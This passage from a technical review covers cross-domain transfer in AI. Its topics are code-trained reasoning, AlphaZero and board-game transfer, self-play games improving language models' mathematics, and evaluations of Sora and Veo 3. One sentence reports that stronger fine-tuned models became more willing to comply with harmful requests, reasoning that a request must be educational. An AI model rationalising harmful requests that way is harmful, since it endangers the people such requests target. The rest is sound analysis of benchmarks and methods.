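| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 37.5 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 56.5 | 30.3 | 44.2 | 32.0 | 19,400 |
| 40 | 89.9 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 16.2 | 10,000 |
| 160 | 94.2 | 55.6 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 5,600 |
| 640 | 95.7 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 66.9 | 4,700 |

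After 20 training steps, the model did worse than at the start on every test in the table, but by the end of training it did much better. The dip may have occurred because the model wrote extremely long answers early in training. In the mathematics version of the experiment, Ren and colleagues found that the model repeatedly pursued unproductive ideas in such answers. Later, it wrote shorter answers and checked its steps more effectively. Results from only the first 20 steps would have suggested that training on programming solutions harms reasoning elsewhere.

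The subject matter of the training data made surprisingly little difference. Training on worked mathematics solutions produced a final MATH500 score of 95.1, while training on the same number of programming solutions produced 95.7, although each dataset led to better results on the hardest tests in its own field. Even worked solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the MATH500 score to 91.5 and the programming score to 43.8. When Ren's team removed the long reasoning from the mathematics solutions and kept only the final explanations, the scores were 82.4 and 40.3. The written-out search for a solution therefore seems to have mattered more than the mathematics or code in it.

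In the mathematics experiments, weaker models trained on the same solutions improved little or got worse, and tended to copy only the length of the reasoning. The stronger models improved but also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request must be for educational purposes.

Qwen3-14B-Base's improvement shows that reasoning learned from programming problems can be useful outside programming. But none of this is evidence about pretraining on programs, because the model had finished pretraining before the experiment started and the solutions came from models that could already reason at length. Ordinary source code rarely contains such reasoning.

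### Why the studies disagree

Studies differ in what they count as code. Zhao and colleagues report that Aryabumi's team included HTML, CSS and Markdown. A Markdown file may be mostly prose, so including it can add facts and explanations that pure code lacks. This could explain why Aryabumi's team found gains in general reasoning and Zhao's team did not.

Comments are a less likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues removed them, but Waheed and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on code did nearly as well without them. Comments could still matter more in pretraining, when a model first learns how English descriptions relate to programs. A tutorial or notebook also contains much more explanation than a comment.

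The studies also differed in which text the code replaced. When Petty and colleagues kept the total fixed, code replaced ordinary English web pages, which presumably contain little mathematics, and arithmetic improved. In Zhao's experiment, code replaced text from a large collection of proofs, derivations and solved problems. Code could easily be better than average web text for learning about numbers but worse than mathematics.

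The tests differed just as much. Petty's multiple-choice arithmetic questions each involved a single calculation, and programs are full of numbers and operations, so it is unsurprising that code helped somewhat. Competition problems require a model to find a line of argument, which programs without explanations rarely show. Zhao's main model fits this pattern, since code had almost no effect on its GSM8K score and clearly lowered its MATH score, but the OlympiadBench scores of the other four models do not fit.

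Scale probably matters too, but its effect varies by skill. Code helped larger models more than smaller ones at tracking the contents of boxes, while Zhao's two dense models both lost a little in mathematics. The most direct test of Zhao's explanation would be to keep the pure code in pretraining but replace the code-text mixtures with text that contains the same amount of mathematics. If structured explanations caused the earlier gains, reasoning scores should fall.

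## AlphaZero: one algorithm, a separate network for each game

AlphaZero used the same training method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. People often describe it as a program that taught itself all three games, which can wrongly suggest that skill at one game helped with the next.

Silver and colleagues adapted that method from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go. Chess and shogi were the harder test because AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point on the board, was better suited to Go. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend mostly on neighbouring stones. In chess, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can give checkmate from the far side of the board.

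AlphaZero is more general than AlphaGo Zero partly because it drops a step that relied on Go's symmetry. AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight training examples from one. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero doesn't do it, even in Go. AlphaZero also estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, which allows for draws.

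### How AlphaZero learns a game

The network takes a board position $s$ and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a number, $v$, that estimates the result for the player to move. A win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

AlphaZero doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not examined yet, and the network then evaluates that position. At every step along the way, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest score. Fujita (2024), in *AlphaViT*, gives the score in this form:

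$$Q(s,a) + C\,p(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, $p(s,a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N(s,a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is how often the search has visited the position. $C$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose $C$ is 1 and a position has three legal moves and 16 visits so far (the numbers are invented):

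| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B, although the network gives A a higher probability and A has the better average so far. If B keeps leading to good positions, it will end up with more visits than A. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. If 240 of them went through A, 480 through B and 80 through C, AlphaZero would choose its move at random with probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

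These proportions are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, because the search has looked ahead. They therefore serve as a training target. The other target is the final result of the game, $z$, which AlphaZero gets by playing both sides to the end. Training minimises

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, it is $(1-0.2)^2$, or 0.64. The second term measures the mismatch between the network's move probabilities and the search's. In the example it is 1.11. If the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly, it would fall to 0.90, its minimum for this target. The last term penalizes large weights ($\theta$), which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training games. As the network improves,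 the search gets stronger and produces better training targets.

Nothing in this formula refers to a particular game, so Silver and colleagues could use it unchanged for all three.

### What differed between the games

The design of the network, the search settings, the learning rates and the number of training steps (700,000) were also the same. But Silver and colleagues had to supply each game's rules, which the search needs to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game. They also ended chess and shogi games that ran too long and counted them as draws. Other differences follow from the rules:

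| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes in the input | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Entries in the move output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Noise setting | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (hours) | 9 | 12 | 34 |

A plane is a grid the size of the board that records one kind of information, such as where a player's knights are. For chess, the input has 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, 12 for the pieces and two for repetitions. Another seven planes record the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

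The noise randomly changes the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that self-play sometimes tries moves the network would overlook. Silver and colleagues scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game and kept all other search settings the same across games.

The move outputs make it impossible to use one game's network directly for another. The chess network's move output is a stack of 73 planes, each with 8 × 8 squares. The square identifies the piece to pick up, and the plane describes how it moves. Of these planes, 56 are for moves in a straight line (up to seven squares in eight directions), eight are for knight moves, and nine are for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. For example, the move that advances a pawn from e2 to e4 is the entry at e2 in the plane for two squares north.

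In Go, a player places a stone on one of 361 points or passes, so the output has 362 entries. Every entry in the chess output represents moving a piece already on the board, so none can represent placing a stone. The chess network also couldn't take a Go position as input, because its first layer takes 119 planes and a Go position has 17. Shogi is slightly closer to Go because players can drop captured pieces onto empty squares. Seven kinds of piece and 81 squares give 567 entries for drops, but most points on a Go board would still have no corresponding entry.

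The exact encoding seems to have mattered little for learning. When Silver and colleagues replaced the planes with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower but reached almost the same final result.

### Match results

The 2017 preprint reports three matches of 100 games, with one minute per move. The opponents were Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs at chess and shogi, and a version of AlphaGo Zero after three days of training:

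| AlphaZero against | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

A claim of algorithm reuse needs to be tested against strong specialists, and each of these opponents was one. Stockfish and Elmo also contained extensive knowledge of their games that AlphaZero lacked, such as hand-designed rules for scoring a position. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine. It also beat Stockfish in matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings, which suggests that its strength didn't depend on steering games into a few familiar positions.

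The conditions may have favoured AlphaZero somewhat. A fixed minute per move stops a program from saving time for difficult positions, and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. In Go, DeepMind had a stronger opponent available, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 100 times as long as the one AlphaZero played.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in 2018 and reports longer matches. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. The chess result is less one-sided than the preprint's, but the conclusion is the same.

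AlphaZero also attracted attention for how quickly it learned, overtaking Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. But those hours involved a large amount of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the training games and another 64 to train the network.

DeepMind later extended the approach with MuZero, which it described in *Nature* in 2020. AlphaZero's search must be given the rules, but MuZero learns its own model of the game. The model predicts only what the search needs, such as the expected result and any points a move would score. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games, which have very different rules and use screen images instead of boards. Each game still had its own network, so MuZero extended the range of the algorithm but not of any single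 network.

### Moving trained weights between games

Silver and colleagues do not report trying to start one game's training from another game's weights. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) report the most extensive test of this in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained AlphaZero-style networks on games from Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 games in a common language.

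Soemers and colleagues first had to make the networks independent of board size. Many game-playing networks end with layers that have separate weights for each position on the board, so they work on only one size. The researchers instead used convolutional filters throughout, since the same 3 × 3 filter can slide over a board of any size. To estimate the game's result, their network summarises each plane in a way that also works for any size.

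Next, the researchers matched the inputs of one game to those of another. They matched pieces by name first, so a bishop in one chess variant matched a bishop in another. If no names matched, they compared the pieces' rules in Ludii's language and counted how many edits would turn one description into the other. In games like Go and Hex, where each player has only one kind of piece, the match was obvious. They then copied the weights for each matching input. In the tests that allowed no further training, inputs without a match started with weights of zero.

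Matching moves was harder. In placement games, such as Go, Ludii represents all ordinary moves with one plane, which marks where the piece goes. In movement games, such as chess, it uses 49 planes for different combinations of direction and distance. To transfer a network from a placement game to a movement game, Soemers and colleagues copied the weights of the single plane 49 times. To transfer from movement to placement, they kept only the plane for moves that start and end on the same square, which is almost always unused. This would let a chess network accept a Go position, but practically none of what it had learned about choosing moves would carry over.

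They then played each transferred network, with no further training, against a network that had trained on the target game itself for 20 hours:

| Source | Target | Transferred network's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller board | Larger board, same game | Frequently above 50%, up to 100% |
| Larger board | Smaller board, same game | Mostly below 50%, frequently above 0% |
| Different board shape or winning condition | Same game otherwise | Well above 0% in only a few cases |
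| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% |
| Three other shogi variants | Hasami Shogi | 20–50% |
| Several games about completing a line | Connect 6 | Above 30% |
| Most other pairs of games | | Close to 0% |

Networks trained on small boards did well on large boards partly because small-board games are shorter and need less computation, so the networks completed more rounds of training in the same 20 hours. This probably also helps to explain the 97% for Minishogi, which uses a 5 × 5 board instead of shogi's 9 × 9. A developer with limited time might still prefer to train on a small board first, but the result doesn't mean that networks learn more per game on small boards.

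Soemers and colleagues also trained the transferred networks on the target game for another 20 hours. Many then did about as well as networks trained only on that game, and many did better. The transferred networks had twice as much training in total, so the results show that existing weights can be a useful starting point, but they don't show that transfer saves computation overall.

In some cases, starting from the old weights made networks play worse even after they had trained on the new game. Hex players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Soemers and colleagues trained networks on a version in which only diagonal connections count, then on versions in which only orthogonal ones do. Many of these networks won far fewer than half their games against networks that had never trained on the diagonal version. The strategies they had learned were wrong for the new game, and they may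 also have learned to predict ties, which are common in some diagonal versions but impossible in ordinary Hex. A smaller number of networks had similar trouble moving to a game with a smaller board or a different winning condition.

Transfer between board games therefore depends heavily on how similar their rules are. A chess network might give shogi training a useful start, since both games involve moving pieces and trapping a king. Useful transfer from chess to Go is much less likely, because most unrelated games showed almost no transfer. None of these experiments tested either pair.

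### One network for three games

Another possibility is to train a single network on several games from the start. Fujita did this with AlphaViT, which keeps AlphaZero's search and training method but replaces the convolutional network with a transformer. The transformer reads the board as a sequence of small patches, so the board can vary in size, and an extra input identifies the game. The games were Connect 4, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 9 × 9 board) and Othello. The table gives Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 164 points below an opponent can expect to score about 28% of the available points.

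| | Connect 4 | Gomoku | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, one network per game | 2114 | 2038 | 1996 |
| AlphaViT, one network per game | 1846 | 1966 | 2017 |
| AlphaViT, one network for all three | 1950 | 2024 | 1910 |
| Random moves | 755 | 697 | 783 |

The AlphaZero here is Fujita's own small version, which he trained on ordinary graphics cards, not DeepMind's program. Even so, the shared network came fairly close to it in all three games, so one set of weights can hold the skills for several games.

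That is a weaker finding than transfer, because the shared network trained on all three games. In Connect 4, it scored about 100 points higher than the AlphaViT network trained on that game alone, which could mean that the other games helped. But a larger version of AlphaViT, trained for longer, had no such advantage in Connect 4 (1909 for the shared network and 1915 for the separate one). The advantage remained in Gomoku. Fujita suggests that the networks trained only on Gomoku had overfitted, since they got worse after about 1,000 rounds of training and the shared ones did not.

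The shared network also coped badly with a small change in board size. On a 6 × 6 Othello board, which it had never trained on, it rated 1090, below a simple search program at 1363 and not far above random play at 874. The AlphaViT network trained only on 8 × 8 Othello reached 1819 there. Learning more than one game had apparently made the shared network worse at adapting its Othello play to a new board size.

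As in Soemers and colleagues' experiments, training on a small board first often helped. Networks that started from small-board weights did better at Gomoku and Othello than networks that started from random weights, but little or no better at Connect 4.

### From simple games to mathematics

Since 2025, researchers have reported a more surprising kind of transfer, in which a language model practises simple games and gets better at mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. As in AlphaZero, one model played both sides, and its only reward was the result at the end of the game. But whereas AlphaZero started from random weights and used tree search, this model had already trained on a vast amount of text and wrote out its reasoning before each move. If the improvement in mathematics is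 genuine, it is a cross-domain gain that AlphaZero never demonstrated.

Training one model to win from both sides is unstable, partly because the sides can have unequal chances. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by keeping a running average $b$ of the results for each game $G$ and player $p$, and rewarding the model only for the difference:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, subtracting those averages gives the first player 0.6 for a win and the second 1.4. Without this correction, the models soon stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves, and their average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

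They tested each model before and after 400 steps of training. The scores below are averages over eight tests, six in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions on science and other subjects. The last column is for models that did not play but learned to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model:

| Model | Before | After self-play | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 |
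| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

The "Base" models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The two models already trained to follow instructions or to reason at length gained only 2.0 and 1.4. So the games may mostly have brought out abilities that the usual later training brings out anyway.

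Liu and colleagues argue instead that the models learned ways of thinking from the games. In one Kuhn poker example, a model holding the lowest card faces a bet and folds after calculating that it would lose two chips by calling and only one by folding. A mathematics problem may require the same kind of calculation, or going through cases one by one. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the models' reasoning late in training. It found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% and 28%, respectively.

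Similar rates in games and mathematics don't show that one caused the other, because a model that already used case analysis in mathematics would give the same result. An increase in mathematics solutions during training would be better evidence, but it could also have other causes.

Their comparison of opponents is more informative. Models that played against an opponent making random moves got worse, and models that played against a fixed opponent, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved less than those that played against themselves. Playing well against a good opponent therefore seems to matter, not just practising in the game's format.

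### Rival explanations for the gains

One possible explanation is that the models mainly learned to present their answers properly. Liu and colleagues' results on other games are consistent with this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won an average of 18.7% of its games and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%. At a dice game called Pig, the base model won only 0.2% of its games, while every trained model won at least 97%, including one that had practised only negotiation. This improvement seems to come more from learning to give usable answers than from learning to reason about dice.

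Answer format can distort test scores too. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined models that had trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. Scoring programs often look for the final answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. On one question, both the original model and the trained one correctly chose B, but the original wrote it in a sentence and got no credit. Lyu compared the usual scoring programs with one that also accepts answers written in sentences. For four models with about 7 billion weights, the average reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. The share of the gain that came from format was therefore

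$$\frac{22.5-4.0}{22.5} \approx 82\%$$

Lyu did not test Liu and colleagues' models, but the problem could affect them. When their training broke down, the models wrote game moves such as "bet" inside the same kind of box, which suggests that they learned to use it from the games. Learning this format could have raised their scores on the two multiple-choice tests. For those tests, Liu and colleagues also took the Qwen base models' scores from prompts with worked examples, so the scores before and after training may not be strictly comparable.

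Format is a less convincing explanation for the mathematics scores. Lyu found that the original models already put nearly all their answers in boxes on mathematics problems without answer options, so there was almost no gain from format even with scoring programs that read only the box. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on the six mathematics tests rose from 32.4 to 42.9, about as much as its average on all eight tests. Lyu also found almost no format gain in a larger model, with 32 billion weights, so the 82% is not a general rule.

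The models may also have seen some of the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined Qwen models that improved at mathematics even when their rewards had nothing to do with correct answers, and traced the improvement mainly to memorised problems from MATH-500, one of the tests Liu and colleagues used. On a new test whose problems the models had not seen, only accurate rewards produced consistent gains. Rewards for winning at poker also have nothing to do with the answers to mathematics problems, so they might simply have made Qwen recall more of what it had memorised.

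Some of Liu and colleagues' results count against this. Qwen3-4B-Base improved less on MATH-500 than on any of the other seven tests, and Octothinker, a Llama-family model, also gained 8 points. If any reward at all were enough, random opponents should have worked almost as well. Memorisation could still account for part of the Qwen models' gains, since the other tests also use published problems.

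Later experiments also found gains from games, with similar limits. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on records of game searches that ranked the possible moves by value. The average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Qwen3-8B's mathematics gains came with its reasoning mode switched off, because with the mode on it was already close to its maximum on these tests. This fits Liu and colleagues' table, where models that already reasoned well had little to gain. The paper also found that neither making legal moves nor writing longer reasoning was enough by itself to produce the improvement.

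In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that deals with the format problem better. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, and other copies on mathematics or code. They then tested the models on new problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning tasks. The copy trained on games got 63.48% right, more than the original model or the copies trained on mathematics or code. The mathematics and code copies had also practised giving answers that a program could check, so a better answer format is unlikely to be the whole reason for the games copy's lead. However, the model did not learn these games through self-play, and Reasoning Gym includes puzzles and games as well as arithmetic and algebra. Grid games may be closer to that mixture than mathematics or code is.

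## What Sora and Veo 3 did beyond making videos

Sora and Veo 3 are closer to GPT-2 than to AlphaZero. Each is a single trained model, and people have looked for extra skills in it by changing only the prompt, whereas AlphaZero's developers had to train a new network for every game.

### Learning to remove noise

Sora is a diffusion model. To train one, developers take a real clip, add random noise to it, and adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the clean clip. OpenAI first compressed each video in both space and time with a separate network, then cut it into patches, each covering a small area for a short time. Patches serve the same purpose as tokens in a language model. A still image counts as a video with one frame, so Sora could train on both images and videos.

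OpenAI did not publish Sora's exact formula. One common version mixes the clean clip $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ in proportion to a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and penalises the squared error of the model's prediction $f$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert f(x_t, t, c) - x \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is a text description of the clip. Suppose one number in a patch is 0.8, its noise is −0.5, and $t$ is 0.6. The model receives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5), which is 0.02. If it predicts 0.5, the squared error is 0.09.

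When $t$ is small, most of the clip is still visible and the model only has to restore fine detail. When $t$ is close to 1, almost none of it is left, so a good prediction depends on the description and on what usually happens in videos. To make a new video, the system starts with a grid of pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the user's description.

The formula has no term for objects or three-dimensional space. But if a dog in a training clip walks behind a tree and comes out on the other side, a model that keeps track of the dog will have lower error. GPT-2's training objective rewarded translation in the same indirect way.

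### Why the data is broader than the objective

The descriptions have to match the videos closely, or the model can't learn which words go with which events. OpenAI therefore trained another model to write detailed captions and used it on every video in Sora's training set. When someone used Sora, a GPT model expanded their short prompt into a long description in the same style. So even in 2024, Sora's output depended partly on a language model.

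Wiedemer and colleagues, who ran the Veo 3 study, attribute the breadth of language models to large-scale training on web data with a generative objective, and note that video models are now trained the same way. Besides filmed scenes, web video presumably contains screen recordings, drawing lessons, photo-editing tutorials and animated puzzles. A clip of a pen tracing a route through a maze is a worked example of maze solving, much as a French quotation followed by "which means" is one of translation.

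Briakou and colleagues counted the translations in PaLM's data, but neither company's report gives a count of such clips. One small clue that the data matters is that Veo 3 did better at colouring in each object in a photograph when Wiedemer and colleagues asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66, on a scale explained below). They suspect this is because green screens are so common in video.

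### What OpenAI claimed for Sora

In its February 2024 report on Sora, OpenAI listed several abilities that it said had appeared as training scaled up. Sora could keep scenes consistent as the camera moved and preserve people, animals and objects while they were hidden or out of the frame. It could also show the same character in several shots. Some actions left lasting marks, such as a painter's strokes on a canvas or a bite taken out of a burger.

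Sora could also imitate Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. If the prompt mentioned the game, Sora produced footage of a player moving around the game's world, though people could not play it as a game. OpenAI described this as controlling the player and rendering the world at once. This is fairly close to the training task, since predicting clean frames of a Minecraft recording already requires predicting what the player does.

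Sora's editing abilities are arguably better examples of skills it was not trained for. It could extend a video backwards in time, join two unrelated videos with a smooth transition, or change the style and setting of an existing clip. OpenAI made the style and setting changes using a known technique for editing with diffusion models, without retraining Sora.

OpenAI also acknowledged failures in the report. Glass did not shatter properly, food did not always change when someone ate it, long videos became incoherent, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Objects persisted "often, though not always". OpenAI still concluded that making video models larger was a promising path towards simulators of the physical world.

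All of this evidence consists of selected examples. OpenAI called its evaluation qualitative and gave no success rates. It listed eating among both Sora's abilities and its failures, and one clip of each can't show which is typical. OpenAI said that Sora had generated every video on its product page "without modification", which rules out editing the videos but not discarding bad ones. Even the chosen clips had flaws. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a commentary on Sora's release, points out that in a video of two pirate ships battling in a cup of coffee, the rim of the cup leaves the frame and later rises out of the waves.

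The claim that these abilities came from scale has similar support. OpenAI showed samples generated from the same prompt and starting noise at increasing amounts of training, and the quality clearly improves. But better-looking video doesn't necessarily have more reliable object permanence, which the report did not measure at any scale. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the original Sora as the "GPT‑1 moment for video". This comparison to GPT-2's predecessor is fairly modest and probably fair.

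### How Google DeepMind tested Veo 3

Wiedemer and colleagues' study, from September 2025, provides much more quantitative evidence. They gave the model a picture to use as the first frame and a written instruction, such as to turn all the edges into black outlines and let everything else fade away, and the model produced an eight-second video. They analysed 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured, most of them with both Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. The 62 tasks judged by eye account for only 744 of the videos, while mazes, one of the measured tasks, account for 8,000.

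These are the main measured results:

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialist |
| Segmentation (colouring in each object) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Separating and lining up 1 to 9 animals | up to 93% | Veo 2 near chance |
| Mazes on a 5×5 grid | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

The edge score is an F1 score that compares the model's edges with outlines drawn by people, where 1 is a perfect match. It probably understates what Veo 3 can do, because the human outlines leave out details such as foliage and tyre treads, and Veo 3 lost points for including them. For segmentation, the score is the area the model's region and the true region share, divided by the area they cover together. If each region has 10,000 pixels and they share 8,500, the score is 8,500 / 11,500, or 0.74. The photographs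 were easy, with one to three large objects each, and a specialist segmentation model still did better.

The other measured tasks were image editing, visual analogies and completing symmetrical patterns. In the analogies, the model was shown one object changing and had to change another in the same way. Veo 3 could apply changes of colour and size, but it scored below the one in three expected from guessing on reflections and rotations, because it tended to flip or turn the object along the wrong axis.

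Edge detection and segmentation are therefore fairly secure examples of skills a model was not trained for, though specialist systems perform them better. These skills may not depend on video, since an image editor did equally well at segmentation.

Wiedemer and colleagues make a stronger claim about mazes, comparing Veo 3's frame-by-frame solutions to the intermediate steps a language model writes out. They call this "chain-of-frames" reasoning. Their comparison with Nano Banana, which draws the whole route in a single image, gives the claim mixed support. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, so those mazes don't seem to require step-by-step frames. But it failed completely on irregularly shaped mazes, which Veo 3 could sometimes solve.

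### What ten attempts and the best frame hide

Under best-of-ten scoring, a maze counts as solved if any of ten videos solves it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$P_{10} = 1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

Setting $P_{10}$ to 0.78 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.22^{1/10} \approx 0.14$$

So a model that solves a 5×5 maze only about one time in seven would reach 78%. The same calculation for other results gives:

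| | Best of ten | Implied rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3, 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% |
| Veo 2, 5×5 mazes | 14% | 1.5% |
| Veo 3, counting animals | 93% | 23% |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 9 | 69% | 11% |

The last two rows make the 93% score on the animal test less impressive, because someone who guessed the number of animals ten times would be right at least once in 69% of cases.

The 14% estimate assumes that every maze is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the true success rate per attempt is between 14% and 78%. It would be 78% if Veo 3 always solved 78% of the mazes and never solved the rest. The true rate is probably nearer 14%, because Wiedemer and colleagues report that scores generally rose a lot between one attempt and ten, which would not happen if each maze were either always or never solved. In a separate test with a single maze, in which a mouse had to find cheese,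 2 of 12 videos succeeded.

Taking the best of ten also assumes that someone can recognise the best one. This is easy for mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues used a program that followed the moving circle through each video and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved, and a user could do the same. For edge detection, finding the best attempt requires the correct outlines, which a user who needs Veo 3 for the task wouldn't have.

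Best-frame scoring also selects the best frame within each video. An eight-second video at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, so Veo 3's segmentation score of 0.74 comes from picking the best of up to 1,920 frames across ten videos per photograph. The researchers also scored the last frame, which avoids this selection but can understate Veo 3's performance, because the model often keeps animating the scene after finishing the task. In one test, they added a spinning colour wheel to the corner of the picture to give the model something else to keep moving.

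Best-of-ten scoring is a sensible way to test whether the model can sometimes solve mazes, because one clean solution is good evidence that it can. But the score provides little evidence about whether anyone could rely on the skill.

### Whether a language model did the work

A language model rewrote every prompt, so Wiedemer and colleagues' scores measure the rewriter and Veo together. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation from the picture alone, so the rewriter probably did not supply those answers.

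When the researchers typed out the maze in text characters, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9×9 ones. Gemini struggled when the maze was an image, even though the researchers had drawn the start and goal as squares to make the grid easier to read. So a language model can solve a small maze, but it needs the picture converted into text first.

The gap between Veo 2 and Veo 3 is also evidence against the language model as the explanation. Both went through the same service, so a prompt that contained the correct route should have helped both. Veo 2 usually failed by making illegal moves early in the video. It may have been too poor at following directions to benefit from such a prompt, but in that case Veo 3 had still learned to follow them.

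The check covers only those three tasks. In other tasks, such as putting only the toys in a bucket, a language model could have supplied the answer. It could also have helped just by making an unclear instruction clearer, which can make a large difference to Veo 3's results.

### How much the wording mattered

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on the symmetry task. Veo 3 saw a grid with a pattern on the left half and had to complete the right half, which meant getting all 80 cells right. Some patterns were familiar shapes, such as hearts and letters, and others were random. They tried ten prompts that all asked for the same result. These are the scores for five of them, with one attempt per pattern:

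| Prompt, in short | Familiar shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reflect the pattern and keep the existing cells | 48% | 68% |
| Reflect the pattern | 28% | 40% |
| You're a master symmetry solver; fill in the right side | 24% | 8% |
| Make a realistic animation that completes the pattern | 12% | 4% |
| Time-lapse of an artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

The best and worst of the ten prompts differed by 40 points on shapes and 64 points on random patterns. With only 25 patterns of each kind, small differences between prompts mean little, but these gaps are large. Someone who had tried only the realistic animation prompt would have concluded that Veo 3 could barely do the task.

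The prompts may have brought out different skills. All four prompts that told Veo 3 to "reflect" the pattern worked better on random patterns than on familiar shapes, while five of the other six worked better on shapes. Perhaps "reflect" made the model copy the cells across, which works for any pattern, while the other prompts made it finish a picture it recognised.

Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on Veo 3's ability, since a better prompt might always exist. They describe the results as best-effort estimates from carefully chosen prompts, and for the main symmetry test they used the second-best of ten prompts. The lower-bound argument is right for any one task, but it complicates comparisons between models. They gave Nano Banana its own, often much shorter prompts, and better ones might have raised its scores too.

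### The 62 tasks the researchers judged themselves

For each of the other 62 tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues watched 12 videos and decided which had succeeded. Nearly every task used a single picture, so a high score shows only that Veo 3 could do the task repeatedly on that picture.

Veo 3's results varied widely by task. It sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 videos and outlined the edges in 11. It coloured a black-and-white picture correctly in only one video, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. Going by the rates in the paper's appendix, it succeeded at least half the time on 41 of the 62 tasks. It did best on perception, reaching that level on 9 of the 10 tasks with a score, and worst on what the researchers classed as reasoning, reaching it on only 7 of 15. One of its perfect scores was for removing noise, which diffusion models are trained to do.

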